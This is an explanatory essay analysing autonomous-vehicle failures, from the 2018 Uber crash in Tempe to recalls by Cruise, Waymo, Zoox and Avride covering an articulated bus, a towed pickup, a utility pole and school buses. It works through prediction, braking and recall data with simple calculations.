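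Lost history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, long enough for Herzberg to walk well over a metre sideways. The software had a usable history again for most of that time, yet it kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles, following the lane, than to the motion the lidar had measured. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its timeline lists.

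The software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road at that spot under any of the four labels. Away from a crosswalk, it did not assign that goal even to pedestrians. It could still project a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if the pedestrian label lasted, but it never labeled her a pedestrian.

### What half a second of history could have shown

The woman's positions alone were enough to predict the collision. She was about 10 feet from the median curb when the car first detected her, and, judging by the lane widths, the car's lane was roughly 33 to 47 feet from that curb. If she walked at a steady pace, she covered about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, a brisk 1.6 metres per second.

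If the software had kept her positions from the first lidar detection, 5.2 seconds before impact, it could have projected her path half a second later. By then she was 0.8 metres closer to the car's lane. At that pace she would enter the lane in about 3.5 seconds and leave it in about 6, so she would be in it when the car arrived in 4.7 seconds. This calculation works equally well for a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object.

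Such a simple forecast would also cause false alarms, because many people walk up to the edge of a lane and wait. But Herzberg was already in the roadway, and a car can respond to an uncertain forecast by slowing down slightly. That would have given it more time to find out whether she was going to stop.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 of the acceleration of gravity. It had also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). These limits determine how late the car could begin to brake and still stop in time. From 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph:

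- Braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. The car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 20 × 1.4 − ⅙ × 5 × 1.4³ ≈ 25.7 metres.
- From the remaining 15.1 m/s, maximum braking stops the car in 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres.

The total stopping distance is 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so it had to start braking about that long before the impact to stop short of Herzberg. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, and it detected the emergency only 0.9 seconds later.

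Uber had deliberately designed the software to delay braking in an emergency, which it defined as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding its braking limits. During this delay, which Uber called action suppression, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe.

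This rule left the car little chance to brake, so in practice it depended on its operator. If avoiding a collision already requires more than the maximum braking, it will usually require even more a second later, unless the other road user has moved or the car has found a way around.

Uber said it adopted action suppression because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, although the NTSB does not attribute these crashes to false alarms. Early accounts described action suppression more broadly. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, says that emergency braking was not enabled while the car was under computer control.

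At 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The hypothetical rows below use those figures to give a rough estimate of how much the suppressed second mattered.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
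| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Full braking of 0.92 g, reached instantly | Car stops just short |

The last row uses the braking force that Tempe police measured for this car on this road, but real brakes take time to reach that force. Removing action suppression alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking force from building up in time.

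### What Volvo's brakes might have done

The test car, a Volvo XC90, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the braking system could not prioritize one command over the other when they conflicted.

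Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own systems switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the real car was going slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, gives the result some support. A standard XC90 travelling at the speed of the Tempe crash either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

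Volvo's brakes would have come on only two tenths of a second before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The final second was therefore long enough to prevent death or serious injury in most versions, provided that the car could brake hard. But the failure to use the woman's earlier positions mattered more. If Uber's software had predicted her path correctly at 4.7 seconds, it would have had about 2.6 seconds before it needed to brake, even within its own braking limits, and would never have reached the emergency rule. To get the same outcome in the final second, Uber would have had to abandon action suppression and raise both braking limits, and the car would still have had almost no margin for error.

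### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped public testing the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross the road. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

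Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In the NTSB's automation report, Uber says that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. At 4 seconds the car was about 76 metres away, so an average deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², which drivers use in ordinary traffic, would have stopped it in time.

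Uber reported this result itself, for an event its engineers had studied closely, so it is weak evidence about other crossings. The new version also contained other changes that Uber did not list. If the label was right from 88 metres, the classifier had probably improved too, and the simulation cannot show how much of the benefit came from better labels and how much from keeping the history.

Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. But its cars were then driving at 25 mph or less, where a car needs much less distance to stop and does not have to predict as far ahead. The earlier worry about false alarms may still have been justified at 45 mph.

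### Would more labelled examples have been enough?

Uber did not build the possibility of jaywalking into its software's goals, even though people commonly cross city streets away from crosswalks, with or without bicycles. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Uber trained the operators for such encounters using motorised dummies on a closed course. Near the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs against crossing.

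The case is best classed as an unusual configuration. The software's predictions would have fit a cyclist riding along the left lane and, more or less, a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Herzberg and her bicycle were each a familiar kind of object, but the software did not predict that either would move in the direction she was travelling. Her case would probably fall under scenes or scenarios in the academic scheme of corner-case levels, although it was unusual only by the software's standards.

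Accounts of the crash disagree about why the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not label anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, likewise wrote that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. One passage in the NTSB's documents connects the missing label with the lack of a crosswalk, but the analysis in the final report says that the system could identify pedestrians and only lacked a jaywalking goal for them. The rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks supports the final report's analysis, since the rule would have had no purpose if the software never labelled anyone there as a pedestrian.

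If the second version is right, more examples of people pushing bicycles could have helped, but only if the pedestrian label had become very steady. Suppose the software received ten detections a second, which fits the intervals in the timeline, and changed the label at one detection in ten. The chance of keeping one label for a full second would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a label that changed only once in 200 detections. If the software kept the object's history when the label changed, the label would not need to be so steady, and no new examples would be needed.

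These labels are also hard to get right. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) counts a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. Some of the paper's images are ambiguous even to people, for instance when the foot is barely visible. Training on such images passes some of that uncertainty to the network, and seeing a person on a dark road from 100 metres away adds more.

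Lidar classifiers still change their labels for the same object. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), researchers tracked 48 road users with roadside sensors. Judged by the label each road user had for most of the time, the software classified 47 correctly. It mistook the other, a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, for a pedestrian. A road user's label could still pass through several classes while the software estimated its size. The researchers suggest adding memory so that the software uses the most probable label over the whole track.

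A majority vote of this kind would not have saved Herzberg. "Pedestrian" never appeared among her labels, so the vote would have produced a wrong one. If that label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system would also have assumed that her goal was to follow the lane. Matching detections by position, whatever their label, is more useful because it preserves the measured motion even when every label is wrong. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) proposes a milder version that treats the class as a hint for matching rather than a strict rule.

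*NOVA* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to objects outside the training labels. It argues that labels for such objects vary from frame to frame, so a tracker should give priority to continuous movement through space. The researchers' tracker uses a small language model to judge whether a new detection continues an existing track. During training, they replace the names of some classes with "Unknown" so that the model has to rely on position, size and motion. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the tracker scored 22 percent on a standard measure of tracking accuracy for unfamiliar classes, compared with 2 percent for an earlier method. For familiar classes it scored 49 percent, slightly below the earlier method's 52. Unfamiliar objects remain much harder to track, at least for published research systems.

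The evidence from the Tempe crash favours changing the software's design, because more training data could not have made it keep Herzberg's tracking history when it misclassified her.

### The operator and the company

Uber's car had a safety driver, so the crash happened in a test of automation, not in a driverless service. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake.

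The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had assessed the risks of its tests poorly, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

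*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that the operator was the only party to face criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (2024).

The safety driver's inattention explains why nobody made up for the software's error, but not why the software made it. Uber's braking rule left emergencies to the driver, whose attention the company seldom checked. The alert meant to warn her sounded two tenths of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react. A driverless car cannot use such a rule, because nobody is there to take over. Its software has to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of the collision.

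## What goes wrong when familiar things appear in unusual arrangements?

Developers can list most of the objects a car will meet on city streets, but not all the ways those objects can combine, as the case of the person with a bicycle in Tempe showed.

### Why arrangements outnumber objects

If a system distinguishes 20 types of object, 10 positions relative to the car and 10 kinds of motion, a single object can appear in 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 ways. Two objects that differ in type, position or motion can appear together in 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 ways, or about two million. The number is about four million if the order matters, as it does when one vehicle tows another. Three objects give more than a billion combinations, and a busy junction contains dozens of objects.

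A developer who wanted 100 recorded examples of each of the two million pairs would need 200 million examples. Ordinary driving would not supply them, because it mostly repeats the common pairs.

A learned system can handle many combinations that were absent from its training data. If 20 object types, 10 positions and 10 motions have separate effects, a network can learn 40 effects instead of 2,000 combinations. Image networks usually apply the same calculation to every part of the picture, so a network trained on trucks on the left can recognise a truck on the right. A network can also learn relations that hold for any objects, such as a closing gap between two of them.

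Networks handle unusual arrangements less well when two features nearly always occur together in the training data. Most vehicles move in the direction they face, so a network that predicts motion from a vehicle's heading and one that predicts it from past positions will make similar forecasts in ordinary traffic, and training does little to favor either. Their forecasts will differ for a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards. Reversing cars provide some counterexamples, but mostly at walking pace. A few hundred well-chosen scenes in which heading and motion differ could teach the network more than millions of ordinary miles.

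### The articulated bus

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus had pulled out from a stop in front of the car, and the car initially detected both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one from the car, and then the bus slowed down.

According to Cruise's filing with NHTSA, the software predicted that the bus's hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. The collision slightly damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

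The software's assumption that the rear of a bus follows the front was correct, but the software relied on a forecast of the hidden front section when it could have measured the visible rear. If the bus was braking at 2 m/s², its rear section would have been 1 metre behind the forecast position after one second and 4 metres behind after two, differences that lidar can easily measure. Because a joint holds the sections together, the slowing rear also meant that the front was slowing.

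This is nearly the reverse of the Tempe failure, where Uber's software discarded a useful history. A car needs to remember some things it can no longer see, such as a child who has walked behind a van. But a forecast for a hidden object becomes less reliable every second, and the software should correct it with whatever is still visible.

Cruise called the event exceptionally rare. Its cars encountered such buses every day and had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. Even very similar conditions seldom produced one in simulation, because the positions, the car's speed and the moment of braking all had to coincide. Yet it is common for a bus to leave a stop, hide its own front from view and slow down within a few seconds. A wrong forecast does no harm if the car is far enough back, so the software may have mispredicted the movement of buses much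 more often than it hit them.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, ten weeks before the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise updated all of them within two days of the crash. Cruise said the update would significantly improve performance near articulated vehicles, but did not explain what the update changed.

### The pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, both collisions happened at low relative speed, and the damage was minor.

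Unlike an ordinary trailer, which swings out on a bend and then falls back into line, this pickup stayed out of line because its rearmost wheels were turned. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a "significant steer angle" on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle. The pickup was facing backwards, so this was its front axle, whose wheels can turn.

A simple model shows the effect. Let *θ* be the angle between the pickup and the direction of travel, *L* the distance from the towing point to the axle on the road, and *δ* the angle to which the wheels are turned. As the tow truck drives straight ahead for a distance *x*, the angle changes at the rate

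d*θ*/d*x* = −sin(*θ* − *δ*) / (*L* cos *δ*).

If the wheels are straight, *δ* is zero and the angle shrinks quickly. If *L* is 4 metres, an angle of 20 degrees falls to about 1 degree within 12 metres, or less than a second at 30 mph. If the wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the pickup settles at 20 degrees, with its trailing axle about 1.4 metres to one side.

Waymo has not published its software's forecast. The software may have treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer and predicted that it would swing out of the lane, or it may have relied too much on the direction the pickup faced. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles as the cause, which fits either explanation. A forecast that simply continued the pickup's recent motion would probably have kept it partly in the car's lane.

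Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. It began installing new software on December 20 and finished on January 12, 2024. It filed the recall in February, after five discussions with NHTSA, and described the arrangement as exceptionally rare. As with the bus, the filing does not specify what the update changed.

### The pole in the alley

In the third case, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley on May 21, 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7794*, a robotaxi-tracking site's copy of the official report, gives the speed as 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

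NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the surface on which the car could drive.
- Perception gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

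The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do. Cars need such an estimate so they don't brake hard for every leaf or plastic bag. A planner can use the score as a penalty when comparing paths. Suppose steering around an object adds 5 points because it makes the stop more awkward. The planner then drives straight through the object if hitting it adds 1 point, but steers around it if hitting it adds 1,000.

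Most utility poles stand behind a curb. If the map marks the curb as a hard edge, the planner stays on the road side of it, so a wrong damage score for the pole has no effect. In the alley, the drivable surface extended to the pole, and the map had no edge there to keep the car away. A parked car or another obstacle beside the pole might also have hidden the error. The recall covers software back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for just over two years.

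Safe Autonomy's blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) argues that the software correctly recognised the pole but had the wrong damage score for every utility pole. It therefore treats the map as correct and the change to it as only a workaround. The post acknowledges that this is partly speculation, and the filing does not show whether the error affected all poles or only some. The post is probably too lenient about the map, because Waymo wrote that it was adding hard edges to make the map meet the company's own specifications, which implies that the map had fallen short of them.

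But the low score was the more serious fault, because the car could meet another pole wherever the map was incomplete. Safe Autonomy also suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, testing ordinary driving through alleys would not have revealed the problem, and Waymo needed to test pullovers there separately.

The pole is a less clear example of an unusual arrangement than the bus or the pickup. Moving it behind a curb would probably have prevented the crash, but so would replacing it with a wall that had a high damage score. Poles are so common that a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the crash. A more likely cause is that the designers assumed a mapped edge would separate the car from most fixed objects.

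Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. The crash came eight days after NHTSA opened its wider investigation of Waymo's driving. The agency closed that investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the later one for gates and chains, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). NHTSA had noted that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects", a description that fits a utility pole in daylight.

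### Similar failures at other companies

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a comparable failure in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A passenger car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car, but its driver had stopped to let the robotaxi through, according to Carrier Management (2025). The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. No one was injured.

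NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the forecast as "inaccurately confident". The level of confidence can matter more than the predicted outcome. Suppose that braking within the lane carries a penalty of 1 point, while steering right carries no penalty if the other car drives on and a penalty of 100 points if it stops. Steering is the better choice only if the other car is more than 99 percent likely to drive on. The robotaxi would therefore steer if it forecast a 99.5 percent chance and brake if it forecast 90 percent, although driving on is the most likely outcome in both cases.

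Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, where a car has less time to correct a wrong forecast. It paused all driverless service after the crash. Two days later it resumed in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and on April 16 and 17 it updated all 270 recalled vehicles.

A second Zoox recall shows how the meaning of a familiar object can depend on its surroundings. A van stopped in a traffic lane may be double-parked or waiting in a queue. It looks the same either way, but a driver may steer around it only if it is double-parked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles among several reasons why Zoox robotaxis unnecessarily crossed lane lines at or near intersections. Zoox counted 62 such crossings between August 26 and December 5, 2025. Some of the robotaxis stopped in front of oncoming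 traffic, but none collided. The recall covered 332 vehicles.

Cars from Avride, another developer, have hit stationary objects that blocked only part of a lane. NHTSA opened an investigation of 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, including some of this type (*ODI Resume PE26003*, 2026). The cars had a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA does not identify the objects, but like the pickup in Phoenix, they were partly in the lane. Software that assigns each object to one lane, as Uber's did in some of its forecasts, may handle such objects badly. Avride has not explained these collisions, so it is only a guess that its software has this problem.

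### What the companies changed

The companies could add new training examples, change how the software predicts motion, increase the penalty for hitting an obstacle, or correct the map. They disclosed little about which of these changes they made, so the third column of the table is partly inference.

| Case | Disclosed repair | What it probably changed | Time to update all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
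| Cruise, bus | Better performance near articulated vehicles | Prediction logic | 2 days |
| Waymo, pickup | New software | Prediction logic, perhaps with new examples | 32 days |
| Waymo, pole | Better response to poles; hard edges in the map | Obstacle costs and the map | 16 days |
| Zoox, driveway | New software | Confidence of predictions | 9 days |
| Zoox, lane crossings | Two software updates | Labels, routing and behaviour at intersections | 115 days from the first event |

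None of the companies mentions new training examples, although any of the updates could have included a retrained network. Cruise had little time in two days to collect and label many recordings of buses, so a change in prediction logic is more likely.

New training examples would have helped most with the pickup. Waymo could simulate tow trucks pulling vehicles at many angles, and a network trained on those scenes should handle the angles in between, though it might still fail on a different type of odd tow. A change in prediction logic can cover more cases. If the software lowers its confidence whenever an object doesn't move as predicted, it will respond more cautiously to the bus, the pickup and arrangements that nobody has thought of. It will also brake unnecessarily more often, because people and vehicles deviate from predictions all the time.

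A higher obstacle penalty protects the car at every pole it detects and scores correctly. A hard edge in the map works even if perception fails, but only where someone has drawn one. The pole crash required all four conditions, so either repair should have prevented it. Making both was sensible because each can work where the other fails.

Avride took a more restrictive approach to its lane-change crashes, updating its software to prevent a lane change when it detects a possible conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles that could move sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. The updates don't require better forecasts of every arrangement, but they depend on the software detecting the conflict, and they may sometimes make a car wait when it could safely move. The recall does not cover the collisions with stationary objects.

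There is little evidence on whether the repairs worked. There is no widely known repeat of the bus, pickup or alley crash, and the closest later events involved different manoeuvres. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11671* (2025) describes a Waymo car that clipped a parked flatbed trailer at 3 mph while leaving a parking space in Culver City, California. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-15670* (2026) describes a Waymo car that reversed into a pole at 1 mph in a Phoenix parking lot. The second crash shows that the 2024 repair did not end collisions with poles, although the car may simply have failed to detect the pole.

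Cruise's bus repair was in use for only seven months before the company stopped its driverless service in October 2023. Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles when it recalled the software that misjudged the towed pickup, and it has since passed 200 million. If such a tow turned up once every 10 million miles, its cars would have met about 19 more. But a single encounter is not enough to estimate a rate reliably, and the true number could easily be two or three. Zoox's lane crossings are the only case in which the company itself reported that its first repair was incomplete. Its November 7 update addressed only some of the causes, and a second update followed in December.

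### Identical failures across a fleet

The two Phoenix collisions happened minutes apart because both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup. Human drivers differ, so one driver's mistake is fairly weak evidence that the next driver will make it. If each driver had an independent 1 percent chance of hitting the pickup, two drivers chosen in advance would both hit it once in 10,000 times. If instead there were a 1 percent chance that a fleet's software had a fault that made every car hit the pickup, the chance that two cars would both hit it would also be 1 percent, and after the first collision the second would be nearly certain.

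The second collision is therefore good evidence that the first was not caused by chance timing or sensor noise, but it helps almost nothing in estimating how often such tows occur, because both cars encountered the same tow.

A fault in shared software does not always cause repeated crashes. Cruise's whole fleet had the fault that caused the bus collision and met articulated buses daily, but only one car hit a bus. That collision depended on a precise sequence of events, whereas the pickup stayed at its angle as it moved through an area where Waymo's cars were driving. A fault is more likely to affect several cars when it depends on an arrangement that lasts.

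This common exposure shows in the recall filings, where Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and Avride each estimated that 100 percent of their recalled vehicles had the defect. With a mechanical fault, such as a bad weld, the share is often much lower. The repair also reaches every car, but not at once. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the Phoenix collisions, which happened only minutes apart. In principle, the first car to collide could have warned the others to stay clear of the tow truck, even before anyone understood the error. Waymo describes no such warning in its account.

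Several Waymo cars have hit fallen utility lines since Cruise's cars did so in 2023. One hit a line hanging in its lane in Phoenix at 29 mph in August 2025, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11546*. Two more hit hanging lines in San Francisco that December, one at 18 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-13509*, and the other at 25 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-13514*. The public copies of these reports omit the days and streets, so it is unclear whether the two cars hit the same line. In April 2026, another Waymo car in San Francisco slowed and moved left for a hanging line but still touched it at 6 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-14828*. That car had evidently detected the line but probably misjudged how far it reached across the lane.

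## What do driverless cars do when a person or a temporary signal overrides the usual rule?

Waymo's cars have mishandled both a police officer's raised hand, which can override a green light, and a school bus's stop arm, which can halt traffic on a road with no traffic lights.

### How a car can get an override wrong

The simplest failure is to miss the signal. A truck may hide a traffic officer, or low sun may wash out the flashing lights on a bus. Better sensors and more training examples help.

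A car may also recognise the signal correctly but fail to connect it with the right rule. Flashing yellow lights on a school bus warn that it is about to stop, while flashing red ones require other traffic to stop. In many states, oncoming drivers must stop for the red lights on an undivided road, but not if a median separates them from the bus.

Even a driverless car that can apply every rule needs a ranking that determines which one to follow when two conflict. Developers can write the ranking into the planner as a fixed order, express it as penalties for breaking each rule, or have a network learn it from examples. Adding examples directly changes the ranking only in the last case.

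These failures look alike from the outside. A car that drives past a school bus's stop arm may have failed to detect the lights, or it may have detected them but given too little priority to waiting.

### The school bus recall

Waymo attributes its school bus failures to a wrong ranking. On September 22, 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car crossed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and then drove down the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. The two descriptions may refer to the same event, although the car slowed in one and stopped in the other.

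The faulty ranking existed before the August 20 software release, whose new prediction method exposed it. A example with invented penalties shows how the ranking could have been harmless until then. Suppose the penalty is 30 points for impeding a priority vehicle and 10 points for leaving a stopped school bus early. If the software estimates a 10 percent chance that the car is impeding the bus, the expected penalty for waiting is 3 points, so the car stays. If a new prediction method raises that estimate to 90 percent, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 27 points and the car leaves, although the penalties for each action are the same.

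Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025 while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with extended stop arms, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. That wording suggests some cars had passed such buses before the August release too, so the ranking may not have been the only cause. On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected cars had the repair by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event.

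Austin's school district did not think the repair was working. In a memo of November 20, it counted five violations since Waymo's letter of November 5, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The memo is weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still rolling out the update until November 17, and some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

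Waymo declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved its cars' performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It filed recall 25E084 on December 10.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The next documented case came eight weeks after the last car received the update, so old software cannot explain it. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question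 "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

The trouble apparently began with the software's uncertainty about the signals, which a person then resolved wrongly. This does not look like the fault Waymo had repaired, because the car stopped and stayed stopped, and nothing in the account suggests that it moved to clear the way for the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

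A remote agent who is nearly always right may still not be reliable enough for this question. Suppose the software is 70 percent sure that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5 percent.

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 1 percent. The chance is still higher than that after one agent answers "No", so the car should keep waiting or ask a second agent. A second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.1 percent if the two agents' mistakes were independent. Waymo has not explained how its cars weigh an agent's answer against their own sensor readings.

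### The recordings of Austin's buses

In early December 2025, between the repair and the Oltorf Street case, the Austin school district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, School Transportation News reported. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said that it was reviewing the results. A developer would want such recordings if its cars could not determine whether a bus's lights were on, as happened on Oltorf Street a month later.

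By late January the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and a district spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. The NTSB mentions another on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On March 25, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

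Collecting targeted data therefore did not end the problem within three and a half months. But this is a poor test of what such data can do, because Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained on the recordings or when its cars first ran software built from them. A parking lot also lacks the oncoming lanes and passing traffic of a street like East Oltorf. Recordings of light patterns mainly improve recognition, so they might have made the January car's question unnecessary, but they would not have corrected a wrong ranking of duties or the agent's answer.

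### NHTSA's query into the repair

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's repair was adequate and can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's document, which identified "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the repair. NHTSA replaced its original investigation with the query, which will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

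NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Its document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district, while Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The 19 is probably an older count, because the district had reached 23 by January. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that all of the district's buses have had stop-arm cameras since 2016. This may partly explain why Austin stands out, since a district without cameras would record far fewer violations.

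NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the repair shows that they did not stop, but the repair could still have made them much less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before November 17, and the period after that includes at least six months of school. If the number of incidents per month had stayed the same, about three quarters of them would have come after the repair. If it had fallen by half, the share would still be 60 percent. Growth in Waymo's driving would raise the share further.

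Besides the early departures that the recall addressed, NHTSA asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus just as it began to extend its stop arm, and about any passing while the arm was out. Some of the later incidents may therefore have had other causes, as the one on January 12 apparently did. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman judged in early 2026 that the recall had failed to fully address the issue. That judgement holds even if the update fixed the exact fault Waymo described.

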